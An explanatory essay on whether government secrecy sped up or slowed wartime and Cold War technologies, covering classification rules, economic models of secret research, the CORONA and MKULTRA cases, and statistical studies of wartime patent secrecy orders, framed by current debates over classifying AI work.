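# Did classification speed up or slow down wartime and Cold War technologies?

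## What classification is, and what counts as speeding up or slowing down

Classification is a government's legal restriction of information to people it has cleared, for national security reasons. During the Second World War and the Cold War, governments developed radar, codebreaking machines, some of the first electronic computers, nuclear weapons and stealth aircraft under these restrictions. Some of these projects went from idea to working device in a few years, and others took much longer. Officials, historians and economists have argued since 1945 about how much secrecy sped up or slowed down these projects.

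The question has returned because the US government now applies some of the same methods to artificial intelligence. In November 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a federal program of AI for science, which the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) compares in "urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. Another order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), set up classified tests of the hacking abilities of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out mandatory licensing. Two months later, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin 2026) reported that officials would not publish the resulting framework. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei 2026) reported that the administration had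 asked leading AI companies to pause work on mathematics that could help break encryption. Some people want the government to go further. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) cites a 2024 recommendation to Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman) argues for public ownership of the companies.

### The instruments of secrecy

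The American classification system is fairly recent. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, a reference work for the US Energy Department's classification officers, reports almost no restrictions on the exchange of scientific and technical information in the United States before 1940. The armed services kept a few technical secrets, and their radar research of the 1930s may have been the first major scientific effort they classified. Companies guarded trade secrets, and scientists sometimes held back results so that they could publish first. In early 1940, a few physicists voluntarily began to withhold papers on nuclear fission from journals because they feared that Germany would use them, but they still shared the results with other American researchers in the field. Government secrecy followed later that year, when the new National Defense Research Committee put university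 scientists to work on weapons, often in their own laboratories.

Classification levels grade information by the harm its disclosure would do. In March 1940, President Franklin Roosevelt issued an order approving three markings that the Army and Navy already used: Secret, Confidential and Restricted. The Office of War Information defined them for the rest of the government in September 1942, and added Top Secret in March 1944 to carry out an agreement with Britain. As Quist recounts, President Harry Truman extended the system to every executive agency in peacetime in 1951, which alarmed Congress and the press. The United States has since dropped the Restricted level. Today officials mark information Confidential if its release would damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if the damage would be "exceptionally grave".

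The 1942 definitions let officials choose the lowest marking, Restricted, when the benefit of wider circulation for completing a particular project outweighed the extra security of a higher marking. The people who wrote the rules evidently expected secrecy to slow some projects.

Under the need-to-know rule, a person may see classified information only if they have a clearance and their work requires the information. The same 1942 regulation applied this rule across the civilian government: nobody was entitled to classified information "solely by virtue of his office or position". But a Security Advisory Board created in 1943 found federal employees reading classified papers on streetcars, proofreading them aloud in common areas and sending them to unapproved commercial printers, according to the History News Network's *The Surprisingly Short History of American Secrecy*. A project's official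 marking is therefore a poor guide to how much secrecy its staff worked under.

Compartmentalization organizes a project around need-to-know, dividing the work so that each person learns only what their own task requires. Intelligence services had long worked this way, but the practice became known in American science through General Leslie Groves, who imposed it on the Manhattan Project. It restricts communication among insiders, so a scientist may be unable to discuss a problem with a colleague in the next group who has the same clearance.

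Congress created a separate category, Restricted Data, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It is unrelated to the old Restricted level. It covers information on the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to generate energy. Other information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is "born secret". The law protects it from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government, until the government removes it from the category. No court has settled whether this is constitutional.

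The US Patent Office issues secrecy orders, which forbid an inventor to disclose an invention and suspend the patent application. Congress first gave the office this power in 1917, revived it in 1940, and made it permanent in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Economists have since studied the World War II program. Unlike the rules above, secrecy orders often apply to private inventors who never sought a government contract.

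Special access programs add controls beyond the normal classification levels. Only named people may have access, each program has its own code word, and officials sometimes deny that a program exists. Military and intelligence agencies ran similar projects before any general rule covered them. President Jimmy Carter's 1978 order on classification set conditions for creating such programs, and a 2009 order is their basis today.

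These instruments affect different people, so a general verdict on "classification" can mislead. A secrecy order may keep an industry from learning about an invention without affecting a government laboratory's own work. Strict compartmentalization can slow the laboratory itself, even if outsiders would have had no use for the information.

### Four outcomes

People who argue about secrecy and speed often treat four outcomes as one: the speed of the secret project itself, the speed of later work in the same country, the delay to rivals, and the growth of safety knowledge.

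The speed of a secret project is measured by the time from its start to a working device. Most people mean this kind of speed when they cite wartime successes. It is affected by rules on who may talk to whom and by the project's ability to hire good people and catch its own mistakes.

Later work at home is what other researchers in the same country build on the discovery, and it can continue for decades after the project ends. Economists call this follow-on invention and often measure it by counting how many later patents cite an earlier one. A country can finish a secret device quickly and still slow this later work if its own companies and universities never learn how the device works. In 1946 the United States decided to release its wartime research in microwave electronics and computing, and Quist relays the view that this significantly increased the American lead in both fields. That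 is an opinion with no measurement behind it, but it shows why the end of a project is too early to judge the effect of classification.

The usual measure of how much classification slows rivals is lead time, the interval between one side having a working technology and its rival having it. Lead time overstates the effect of secrecy, since a rival may also be late because it lacked money, materials or interest. The delay that secrecy causes is the difference between when the rival succeeded and when it would have succeeded with access to the information. In some fields that difference is probably small. In the spring of 1939, three groups in three countries worked out, within a few weeks of each other, roughly how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits. By the end of 1940, scientists in France, Germany, the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and Japan had all begun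 organized work on uranium, most of them with weapons in mind. Quist infers that classifying basic research may delay others but will probably not stop them.

The physicists Frederick Seitz and Eugene Wigner replied to this after American and Soviet scientists exchanged atomic-energy information at a conference in Geneva in 1955. They warned that the United States would find it very hard to stay ahead if the Soviets learned everything Americans knew while Americans remained ignorant of Soviet discoveries. On this view, openness might speed up both countries and still cause the leading country to lose its advantage over the other.

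Safety knowledge is what people know about how a technology fails, harms people or escapes control, and how to prevent it. It can fall behind even when the device is finished on schedule. A classified report has few readers, and Quist points out that none of them may have the expertise to review it properly, so errors that outside specialists would have caught may survive. Secrecy can also protect the public when knowing how a system fails would help someone attack it.

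Secrecy can delay rivals, but it can also damage later work at home. In 1945 the Tolman Committee, which advised the government on what to declassify from the Manhattan Project, considered these effects separately, though it could only make an informed guess at either. It saw good reasons to closely control much scientific information if war was likely within five or ten years, when delaying rivals would be worthwhile. It also believed that such control would weaken the country "disastrously" over a longer period, perhaps twenty years.

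The four can't be added together because there is no common unit for a month saved on a weapon, a patent that nobody cites and a reactor accident. People who agree on all the facts may therefore still disagree about whether the secrecy was worth it.

### Why a successful secret project proves little

Governments classify work that they consider urgent and important, and they give the same work money, scarce materials and first call on the best scientists. The best-known secret projects succeeded, but their success alone does not show whether secrecy helped, because they also had these other advantages. Statisticians call this problem confounding.

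A little notation makes the difficulty exact. Let *S* be the number of years that a secret project took. Let *O* be the number of years that the same project would have taken under looser rules, with the same budget, staff and urgency. The effect of secrecy on its speed is *S* − *O*, and a positive number means that secrecy slowed the project down. Nobody can observe *O*. It is the counterfactual, what would have happened had the secrecy been looser and all else the same. What a historian can observe is *C*, the time that some other, open project took. The comparison then gives

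*S* − *C* = (*S* − *O*) + (*O* − *C*).

The last bracket contains every difference between the two projects apart from secrecy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the secret project took 3 years, that an open project of similar difficulty took 6, and that the secret one would have taken only 2.5 under looser rules. Secrecy then added six months, while money and talent saved three and a half years. Simply comparing the two projects would wrongly credit secrecy with saving three years.

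The bias can also make secrecy look worse than it was, because governments may classify unusually hard problems, which would take longer under any rules. Historians don't see a fair sample of projects either. Agencies have more reason to publicize a secret program that worked than one that failed, and some failures may still be secret.

Holding the money constant leaves out any effect secrecy had on funding. Some governments might never have paid for a project they could not keep secret, since a rival could have copied the results for nothing. If so, secrecy brought in the funding and deserves some of the credit. Whether a funded project would have gone faster with looser rules is therefore a separate question from whether it would have been funded at all. The first question usually matters more to someone designing rules for a project that already has its budget, while the second matters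 to someone deciding whether to start one.

The achievements of the wartime projects led the US government to spend far more on defense research after 1945 than before the war. Much of this research was classified, and many scientists were by then used to working in secret. Later secret programs therefore started with larger budgets and experienced staff, so a comparison across decades confuses the effects of secrecy with those of the growth of the whole research system. The Soviet Union is also a poor control group. A US national panel blamed Soviet secrecy for duplicated effort, slow diffusion of ideas and errors that better peer review would have caught, but Soviet science differed from American science in many other ways.

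### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show how secrecy could change the pace of research, given assumptions about what scientists know, what they want and whom they can talk to. It is useful for finding opposing effects and predicting where each should be strong, but it cannot show how large they were in any actual project.

Statistical studies come closest to solving the problem of confounding. Secrecy orders covered thousands of individual inventions, so researchers can compare how much later work followed those inventions and similar ones without orders. But patent data cover only one instrument of secrecy and mainly one outcome, later work in the same country. A citation is only a rough sign that one inventor learned from another. Patent counts are weak evidence of whether a large weapons laboratory ran faster or slower, and weaker evidence about accidents.

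Case histories with good records can show what happened inside a laboratory, such as one group spending months on a problem that another had already solved, or a rival obtaining a design through a spy. They are most informative when the secrecy rules changed partway through a project while the staff, budget and goal stayed much the same, because the work before and after the change can then be compared. A documented delay shows that secrecy did some harm, but not that its total effect was negative, because the same rules may have prevented a leak that nobody will ever be able to document. Memoirs need particular care, since scientists who resented the restrictions and officers who enforced them both had reason to defend their own side.

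Accident records provide evidence about safety knowledge, which the other sources mostly miss. They are most useful when they show that an operator lacked a warning that someone elsewhere in the system had. They are weak evidence that secrecy raised the accident rate, because an investigator would also need the number of accidents and near misses in comparable open work, and secrecy may have kept some accidents out of the record.

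Official reviews draw on people and documents that outside scholars could not reach at the time, but they usually offer judgments, and a reader has to check the evidence behind them. A 1946 report on the American scientific war effort, which Quist quotes, concluded that "the best security lies in speed, in achievement, rather than in secrecy", and that secrecy had merely slowed American production and reduced the country's time advantage. It cited how often enemy scientists had independently discovered techniques that the United States was guarding. Those discoveries are a good reason to doubt that secrecy delayed the enemy for long, but they are not evidence that it slowed American production. That claim needs evidence from inside the American projects.

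## Theories of how secrecy changes the pace of research

Most arguments that secrecy slows research start from the fact that it stops people from learning what others know. The arguments that it speeds research up are that it hides projects from politicians, managers and rivals who might interfere. The same rules can have both effects at once.

### How secrecy slows work

Secrecy makes scientists repeat each other's work. Quist's *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* explains that a team that doesn't know a problem has been solved will solve it again, losing time it could have spent on a new one. Governments want rivals to waste their resources this way, but researchers at home who lack a clearance waste theirs too.

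Secrecy also cuts off exchange between fields. A need-to-know rule requires someone to predict who will find a piece of information useful, and the most surprising uses are the hardest to predict. Long-distance communication grew out of Luigi Galvani's experiments on frogs' legs, but an official applying the rule to his results would have been unlikely to send them to telegraph engineers. General Groves of the Manhattan Project told a Senate hearing in 1946 that scientists do better work the more they know about their own and related fields, but that military security mattered more in atomic research.

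Much of what scientists learn from each other comes through conversation. In ordinary laboratories, news of outside work often arrives through a few well-connected people, called "technological gatekeepers", who pass it on to their colleagues. Quist writes that classified fields rely mostly on written reports instead and show no sign of gatekeepers.

Weak peer review can do more harm than any of these effects, because a project may build on a mistake for years. In 1912 and 1913 the British navy secretly chose the equipment to aim its warships' guns. Secrecy was a major reason why it picked the worse of the available systems, according to a history that Quist cites, and the choice hurt the navy at the Battle of Jutland in 1916. Projects can also follow dead ends, because the only people cleared to judge a secret weapon are often the ones building it, and they have reasons to carry on.

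Secrecy also hurts recruitment. Scientists earn the respect of their peers by publishing, and in 1949 the US Atomic Energy Commission reported that the prospect of doing only secret work was making it harder to hire them. A 1970 Defense Science Board report described a similar problem. But secret laboratories can offer work that exists nowhere else. In the 1950s the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, argued that the best scientists would leave the weapons laboratories if the United States stopped testing bombs.

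Quist doesn't measure how much time is lost to any of these effects. He cites an estimate that information security can account for up to half the total cost of a classified development project, but adds that nobody has quantified such costs well. The harm is probably greater when fewer of the relevant experts work inside the project. The Manhattan Project succeeded despite being highly compartmentalized, but Quist notes that it employed most of the leading nuclear scientists in the Allied countries.

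### Secrecy and the lead over a rival

Secrecy could help a project finish sooner in two ways. It can protect the work from political interference, since legislators and competing agencies can't cut or redirect a program they have never heard of. It can also let a team try again after a failure, such as an exploding prototype, without facing a public inquiry. Secrecy can lengthen the lead over a rival too, but that doesn't make the project itself any faster.

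An example of the third comes from wartime reactor research. German physicists wrongly measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, so they stopped seriously considering graphite, a form of carbon, for their reactors. American physicists measured it correctly, kept the result out of the journals and built their first reactors with graphite. Quist thinks German research would probably have been much more successful with the correct figure.

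Whether secrecy lengthens a lead depends on how much it delays each side:

*change in lead = rival's added delay − own added delay*

Suppose secrecy delays our project by 4 months and a rival's by 10. Our lead grows by 6 months, although we finish later than we would have without secrecy. If the rival has spies inside our project, as the Soviet Union did in the Manhattan Project, and they cut its delay to 2 months, our lead shrinks by 2 months instead of growing. Our 4-month delay remains whether or not the spies succeed, because our scientists still can't talk freely.

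A government choosing its rules in advance won't know whether spies will succeed. With these numbers, secrecy lengthens the lead on average only if spying has less than a three in four chance of success. At exactly three in four, the rival's average delay is 4 months (a quarter of 10 plus three quarters of 2), the same as ours.

By 1989 the physicist Edward Teller, who had championed the hydrogen bomb, doubted that American secrecy had held the Soviet Union back. *Dr. Edward Teller's Remarks on Secrecy*, a summary from the US Energy Department's information office (OSTI), quotes his conclusion that the country's practices "seem not to have been effective". He still wanted the government to protect precise technical details relevant to military operations, but proposed limiting how long information stays secret. By the formula above, such a limit makes sense if rivals usually catch up after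 a few years, because after that secrecy delays only the side that imposes it.

The "own added delay" could also be negative. If secrecy makes a project faster, the lead can grow even when the rival learns everything.

### Why a manager might prefer not to know

One theory is that secrecy could speed up a project by letting staff test ideas that a manager would refuse to approve. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) argues that some radical inventions at intelligence and military agencies happened because of this secrecy. These agencies discourage colleagues from sharing ideas, although research on organizations mostly finds that such sharing helps innovation.

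Some theorists distinguish external secrecy, which keeps information from foreign rivals and the public, from internal secrecy, which keeps it from colleagues, overseers and superiors. Agencies adopt internal secrecy to protect external secrecy, because fewer people can then leak the information. As a side effect, managers have an excuse for not knowing what their staff are doing. The public expects the head of an ordinary agency to know, but it partly forgives an intelligence chief who didn't.

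Joseph and Poznansky build this into a principal–agent model, a standard tool for studying cases where one person relies on another who can act unobserved. A researcher has an idea, and a manager decides whether to put it into use. A pilot phase can come first, in which the researcher builds a prototype or runs tests to see whether the idea works. Both the pilot and the final deployment cause political damage, such as an accusation of wasting public money or a scandal over a fatal accident. Whoever authorizes a step suffers the full damage from it, and the other person suffers only a fraction.

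A researcher in a secretive agency can run a pilot and then show the manager the results, while one in an open agency has to ask first.

The model needs only a little algebra, given here in simplified notation. Suppose that the idea looks too doubtful to deploy untested. Let *p* be the chance that a pilot gives results good enough to convince the manager, and let *B* be the average benefit of deploying an idea that has passed. Let *k* be the political cost of the pilot, *c* the political cost of deployment, and *x* the fraction of a cost that falls on the person who didn't authorize the step. A manager who approves an open pilot will bear the full cost of both steps, and so approves only if

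*p*(*B* − *c*) > *k*.

A researcher who works in secret bears the full cost of the pilot, but leaves the manager to authorize deployment. The researcher therefore goes ahead if

*p*(*B* − *xc*) > *k*.

Since *x* is less than 1, the second condition is easier to meet. Some pilots will therefore happen only in secret.

In an invented example, a pilot costs 10 and has a one-in-five chance of success, deployment costs 60, the benefit is 100, and the bystander's fraction is a quarter. For the manager, the chance of success is worth 0.2 × (100 − 60) = 8, which is less than the pilot's cost of 10, so the manager refuses. The researcher counts only 15 of the deployment cost, a quarter of 60, so the chance is worth 0.2 × (100 − 15) = 17, and the researcher goes ahead in secret. If the pilot succeeds, the manager will approve deployment, because the benefit of 100 exceeds the deployment cost of 60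 and the pilot's cost has already been spent.

In this model, the boss and the subordinate value the benefit equally and dislike each burden equally, whereas in most principal–agent models subordinates hide things because they want something different from their bosses. Secrecy lets the two split the burdens, which neither would have accepted in full alone.

A manager can do better by not checking on the researcher, even when checking is free and would reveal everything. In the example, the pilot costs 10 and has an expected benefit of 8. A manager who checks must either take responsibility for the pilot, for an expected loss of 2, or shut it down and get nothing. A manager who doesn't check bears only a quarter of the cost, 2.5, and still gets the expected benefit of 8, for an expected gain of 5.5.

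The manager doesn't need to know how controversial the pilot is. The researcher would have asked openly for any pilot that cost less than 8 and dropped any that cost more than 17. The manager therefore bears at most a quarter of 17, or 4.25, which is less than 8, and is better off not knowing in every case. With a larger bystander's fraction or a smaller prize, that might not be true, and the manager would start to check.

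Congress could raise the bystander's fraction by holding managers responsible for what they never asked about. Joseph and Poznansky argue that it might choose not to, because it also wants the inventions and because closer oversight would spread secrets to more people, making them easier for foreign agents to learn.

A researcher working alone could also fake the results, so the manager needs someone who isn't troubled by controversial research but would hate to see the country deploy something harmful. Joseph and Poznansky call such people "unscrupulous patriots".

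In the model, secret pilots should fail more often than open ones, because the ideas are less promising from the start, and the few successes should include more radical inventions. This is another reason not to judge secret research by its famous successes. The model covers only whether an agency tries an idea, not how long the work takes, and it assumes that a secret pilot gives evidence as reliable as an open one. It therefore leaves out every harm in Quist's account.

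### CORONA and MKULTRA

Joseph and Poznansky illustrate the model with two early Cold War programs. CORONA, the first American spy satellite, began as an Air Force project called WS-117L. The project was classified but had little internal secrecy. The Air Force reported its details to Congress, and Air Force Secretary Donald Quarles ruled that nobody could build even a mockup without his approval.

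Quarles would not approve a meaningful development program. Nobody had yet put a satellite into orbit, and he preferred low-risk technology. President Dwight Eisenhower was also promoting the peaceful use of space and trying to cut nonessential defense spending. Colonel Frederic Oder, who worked on the satellite, then helped devise a plan to announce its cancellation, publicly replace it with a scientific satellite, and secretly restart the original under the CIA, whose director could spend money without giving Congress receipts.

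The case is good evidence that an open chain of command blocked the satellite, but weaker evidence that secrecy unblocked it. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, before Eisenhower approved CORONA. Sputnik changed officials' views on whether satellites were possible and how much they mattered, so an open project might have been funded after it too. Joseph and Poznansky treat the period after Sputnik as a separate case because of this change in views. They also don't describe a hidden pilot project that won over Quarles, which is the step their model depends on.

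Secrecy may have helped more once the satellites were flying. The first eight CORONA reconnaissance missions, which began in June 1959, returned no pictures, and the ninth succeeded in August 1960. Anyone nearby could see the launches, but the cover story hid that the failed satellites were for spying. CORONA had taken some 800,000 pictures by 1972, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold*, and the government announced their release in 1995.

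MKULTRA was the CIA's search for a method of mind control. American officials feared that the Soviet Union and China already had one. In April 1953 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, put the chemist Sidney Gottlieb in charge and set aside $300,000 exempt from the agency's financial controls. Gottlieb's staff gave LSD to people without their knowledge or consent. In one operation, sex workers brought men to a safe house in San Francisco, where CIA staff drugged and watched them. The program also included experiments on prisoners overseas.

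The managers behaved much as the model predicts. In one experiment Gottlieb's team secretly drugged Frank Olson, a civilian employee of the Army, who reportedly jumped to his death from a hotel window in the following weeks. The CIA investigated but did not examine the rest of the program. Dulles criticized Gottlieb's "poor judgment" in a letter but did not formally reprimand him, and the experiments continued. In later litigation, the case against Gottlieb could proceed, but the case against his superior Richard Helms could not, because nobody alleged that Helms had taken a direct part in the drugging.

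There is less evidence about motives. Gottlieb never explained why he kept the details from his managers, so Joseph and Poznansky infer his reasons from the circumstances. Helms knew more than Dulles did, and had asked the team to tell him whenever it planned to use LSD. Gottlieb later destroyed the program's files on Helms's spoken order, so historians have fewer records to check.

The model's equations include only what the researcher and the manager might suffer, such as disgrace, prosecution or a bad conscience. They leave out harm to others, such as the people whom Gottlieb's team drugged in MKULTRA, so an arrangement can benefit both officials and still do terrible harm. A Senate committee that investigated in the 1970s found that the tests had continued for years after the CIA knew they were dangerous.

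The program didn't produce a useful technique either. After nearly a decade, Gottlieb concluded that the drugs affected people too unpredictably for use in operations. Joseph and Poznansky take this as a sign of his patriotism, since he admitted failure when nobody was making him stop. The program also looks like one of the dead ends Quist describes. Outside scientists might have reached the same conclusion years earlier, and would probably have objected to the experiments at once.

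### Does openness win long competitions?

Arthur Kantrowitz (1989) argued that in a long peacetime rivalry, a country gains more from open research than its adversaries gain by reading it. His essay discussed the physicist Niels Bohr's remark that openness is the best weapon of a democracy. Kantrowitz knew military research well, having solved the problem of keeping missile warheads from burning up on re-entry and later run a laboratory that built high-powered lasers. He accepted that secrecy is essential in war and that some facts, such as submarine positions, should stay secret in peacetime.

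Kantrowitz distinguished ordinary errors, which anyone can fix without embarrassing a powerful person, from "cherished" errors, on which someone's budget or reputation depends. Critics in open science attack cherished errors in journals and at meetings, but in a secret project the same dispute becomes an internal political fight, which the more powerful side tends to win. Secrecy also holds back new ideas, because an inventor whose superiors reject an idea usually has to win support outside the organization, and secrecy prevents this. Kantrowitz thought that these effects matter little for small, well-planned improvements and a great deal for large advances, which need more trial and error.

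Kantrowitz also argued that wartime secrecy succeeded because people learn only gradually that they can use it to hide failures or defeat a rival agency. In his view, an organization founded in an emergency starts with staff who won't tolerate this, so it can benefit from secrecy for a while before the abuse spreads. He was convinced that the Second World War would have gone quite differently had the United States entered it with a mature secrecy system.

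In terms of the lead-time formula, he claims that a country's own added delay grows. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that secrecy always delays the rival by 10 months, while our own delay starts at 4 months and rises by 2 with each generation of the technology. Secrecy then adds 6 months to our lead in the first generation and nothing in the fourth, and from the fifth onwards it shortens our lead.

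Kantrowitz gave few cases in support. He pointed out that technology had advanced fastest in the most open societies, but those societies differed from the others in many ways. He also warned that scientists like him are biased towards openness. In Reason's *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness*, a profile from the same year, he said he still wanted to learn the history of secrecy to make his case better.

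Kantrowitz's most specific evidence came from cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had objected to open research in the field. It feared that a handful of mathematicians without access to its secrets would show other countries that their codes were weak, or invent codes that even the NSA could not break. Kantrowitz inferred that the agency expected other governments' secret programs to miss what a small open one would find, and asked why the NSA's own secret program would not miss such things too. He proposed that the government fund cheap, unclassified research separately from its secret programs. But secret groups have also stayed ahead of open ones. Researchers at IBM and the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, years before academics published it.

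Private companies are also a problem for his theory, because they develop most of their products in secret and many are very inventive. Competition may explain this, since a company that hides its mistakes from itself will lose customers. Companies also tend to keep their secrets less completely and for less time. Engineers at rival firms sometimes trade help with technical problems, according to research Quist describes, whereas an engineer on a classified program could go to prison for doing so.

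It is also unclear whether the harm from secrecy grows with time. The NSA and the large defense contractors have worked in secret for decades, and their work in the 1980s was not obviously worse than in the 1950s. Bigger budgets could have masked a decline, but anyone who claims there was one needs evidence. This matters because the harm might be worth accepting for as long as rivals lose more, but eventually won't be if it keeps growing.

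Kantrowitz disagrees most directly with Joseph and Poznansky about bold ideas. He thought secrecy hurts such ideas most, because it lets powerful people protect their mistakes from outside critics, while Joseph and Poznansky think it helps such ideas most, because it lets junior people hide risky work from cautious superiors. The answer may depend on who controls the secret. Quarles could stop the Air Force's satellite even though it was classified, because nobody could work on it without his knowledge. If classification hides a project from the public but a cautious official must still approve every experiment, it would do the harm Kantrowitz feared without providing the freedom Joseph and Poznansky describe.

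## Statistical studies of secret patents

The best measurements of how secrecy affects later work at home come from economists' studies of secret patents.

### The wartime secrecy orders

The wartime program began on July 1, 1940, shortly after the fall of France. An inventor who broke a secrecy order could lose the patent and, from 1941, faced up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. There was no appeal. The inventor could offer the invention to the government but could seek payment only if the patent office eventually granted the patent.

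In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) reconstructed the program from agency archives. Patent examiners passed on any application that seemed to concern national defense, and technical staff from up to four agencies reviewed it. One reviewer asked whether the invention bore directly on the war effort and whether the enemy could use the information. A single agency could trigger a secrecy order, but all four had to agree before the patent office would lift one, and this took two to six months. An official at the time described a "natural tendency" to "play it safe" and leave orders in force.

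By mid-June 1945 the patent office had issued 11,182 secrecy orders, covering roughly one in every 25 patent applications, compared with about one in 5,000 between 2005 and 2015. Among applications that eventually became patents, orders covered 61% of those in radar and 71% of those in cryptography in the peak year. Synthetic rubber and fuel refining, which had large civilian markets, were also among the most affected fields.

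On August 30, 1945, officials agreed to cancel all outstanding secrecy orders effective November 30, except where an agency asked to keep an invention secret. Fewer than 800 orders remained at the end of the year, most of them on nuclear inventions.

### Comparing long secrecy with short secrecy

Gross identified 8,475 of the secret applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. These patents received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same type and year. Officials had picked out the important inventions for secrecy, and these would have attracted more citations even without it, so the difference does not show that secrecy encouraged follow-on invention.

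The mass release in November 1945 offers a way around this problem. An invention filed in 1940 could spend five years under an order, while one filed in the spring of 1945 spent only a few months. Gross could therefore compare long secrecy with short secrecy, instead of comparing secret inventions with open ones. Since inventions from 1940 and 1945 also differ in other ways, the calculation subtracts the change among open patents over the same period:

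*effect of shorter secrecy = (secret 1945 − open 1945) − (secret 1940 − open 1940)*

Each term is the share of patents that were later cited at least once. The open patents are those in the same technical class that officials reviewed for secrecy and decided not to make secret.

Among inventors outside the government's research program, secret patents filed in 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely to be cited than open ones, while those filed in 1945 were 6.4 points more likely. About 86% of all patents in this group were cited, so the 12.9-point difference made secret patents from 1945 nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those from 1940. Important inventions are normally cited more often, and long secrecy seems to have removed that advantage.

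The table gives the estimates for each filing year. The delay is how much longer secret patents took to be granted. The other columns show the change since 1940 in a secret patent's chance of being cited, relative to open patents.

| Year filed | Extra delay (years) | Inventors outside the program (points) | Government contractors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 | baseline | baseline |
| 1941 | 2.3 | +2.6 | −5.0 |
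| 1942 | 1.3 | +4.8 | −1.6 |
| 1943 | 0.8 | +8.6 | −4.0 |
| 1944 | 0.4 | +6.9 | −2.4 |
| 1945 | 0.2 | +12.9 | −1.6 |

For the outside inventors, citations generally become more likely as the delay shrinks. The estimates are imprecise. The 1945 figure, for example, is compatible with a true effect between about 4 and 22 points.

Officials ordered secrecy for about 25% of the applications they reviewed in 1941 and 40% in 1945, which suggests that they became less selective during the war. If they had become more selective, the secret inventions of 1945 would have been better ones, and that alone could have explained the result. Gross also found no effect on how often firms cited their own earlier patents. A change in the quality of the inventions should affect these citations, but secrecy shouldn't, because a firm already knows about its own secret inventions.

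Patent examiners, not inventors, supplied most of the citations in this period, so a citation shows only that two inventions were closely related. Gross therefore also traced new words from patent titles, and found that words from inventions kept secret for a long time spread less in later patents. That test used only 561 word stems, few of which came from secret patents.

Patents with shorter secrecy were more likely to be cited by inventions filed three to four years after them, but the difference then faded. For an invention from 1940, those years were 1943 and 1944, when it was still secret. Gross concludes that a generation of follow-on work was lost, but that inventors did not permanently forget the secret inventions. The evidence on timing is weaker than the main result, because the Patent Office began printing citations only in 1947, and many patents from the affected years carry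 none.

### Why government contractors lost less

Gross found no detectable effect on the patents of government contractors. These companies and universities did research for the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the main agency for wartime research contracts. With contractors and outsiders combined, the effect is only 3 points, which could easily be due to chance. The 15% figure therefore applies to outsiders, not to secret inventions in general. The difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

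One probable reason is that contractors could ask permission to disclose a secret invention, especially to military suppliers, as letters from 1943 show. They also had a customer, since the government was paying for their research and wanted to use the results. An outside inventor under a secrecy order might have had neither a partner nor a buyer. Gross's data can't show which of these advantages mattered more.

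If sharing was the main reason, a government could avoid much of the damage to later work by clearing more of the people who could use the information. Strict compartmentalization would lose this benefit. The finding also fits Quist's view that secrecy does less harm when most of the relevant experts have clearance.

The big wartime laboratories worked under government contract, so the result for contractors is the better guide to them. It doesn't prove that secrecy did them no harm, because the margin of error includes an effect about half as large as the one for outsiders, and citations don't measure how quickly work went inside a laboratory.

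### Firms that left the field

Secrecy orders also seem to have changed what companies worked on after the war. Gross checked whether firms that had patented in a field before 1940, and had received at least one secrecy order in it, later filed any patents in that field. Firms whose wartime applications were all made secret were much more likely to stop patenting in the field than firms with only a few secret applications. Relative to the early 1930s, the gap in the chance of patenting was 27 percentage points in 1946–50, 30 points in 1951–55 and 25 points in 1956–60.

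The contractors again showed no detectable change. The effect was largest among firms with fewer than 20 patents before the war, at 67 points in the late 1940s. A small firm with one line of research had little else to sell while the secrecy order lasted, and could not easily afford to return to its old field afterwards.

Some of these firms may have kept inventing but protected their work as trade secrets. Gross doubts that this explains most of the change, because large firms, which are usually the ones that switch between patents and trade secrets, reacted less. Alternatively, the firms with the most secret patents may have done the most military work and left when the war ended, but the contractors, who had also done military work, stayed.

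More direct evidence of lost sales comes from Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer and the company with the most secrecy orders. Gross searched five editions of its product catalog for 572 word stems that first appeared in the titles of chemical patents during the war. About 10% of the stems from ordinary patents appeared in a typical edition. Almost none of the stems from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 the two groups did not differ significantly. Du Pont's customers may have bought substitutes in the meantime, so the loss to the economy could have been smaller than the loss to the inventors.

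### Did the orders keep the secrets?

The orders appear to have kept new technology out of print. Gross counted how often terms from secret patents appeared in other patents and in the millions of books Google has scanned. Before 1945, terms from secret patents were no more common than other new terms. Their use then jumped and stayed higher until at least 1955. Gross gives "radar", "fission" and "penicillin" as examples.

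The secrecy orders don't explain the whole result, because the government had also classified much of its own research on these subjects, and the end of the war gave authors new reasons to write about them. Library books also don't show what foreign governments knew. A spy could have delivered a design to Moscow without affecting these data, so the result is evidence of concealment from the public but not of a longer lead over rivals.

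It is also unclear how much American invention suffered overall. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, which suggests the total damage may have been limited. But there is no good comparison group, because the government was spending heavily in these fields. Gross also left out atomic patents, most of which stayed secret well after 1945, so the study does not cover the war's most closely guarded inventions or the effects of decades of secrecy.

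### Secrecy orders since 1951

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which is still in force, kept the wartime restrictions but let inventors appeal and made each secrecy order expire after a year unless an agency renews it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, lists the act among the precedents for restricting AI research.

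World wars are unusual, so evidence from more ordinary years is useful. The most detailed is in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, in which de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) studied American patent applications filed between 1982 and 2000 whose secrecy orders the patent office later lifted.

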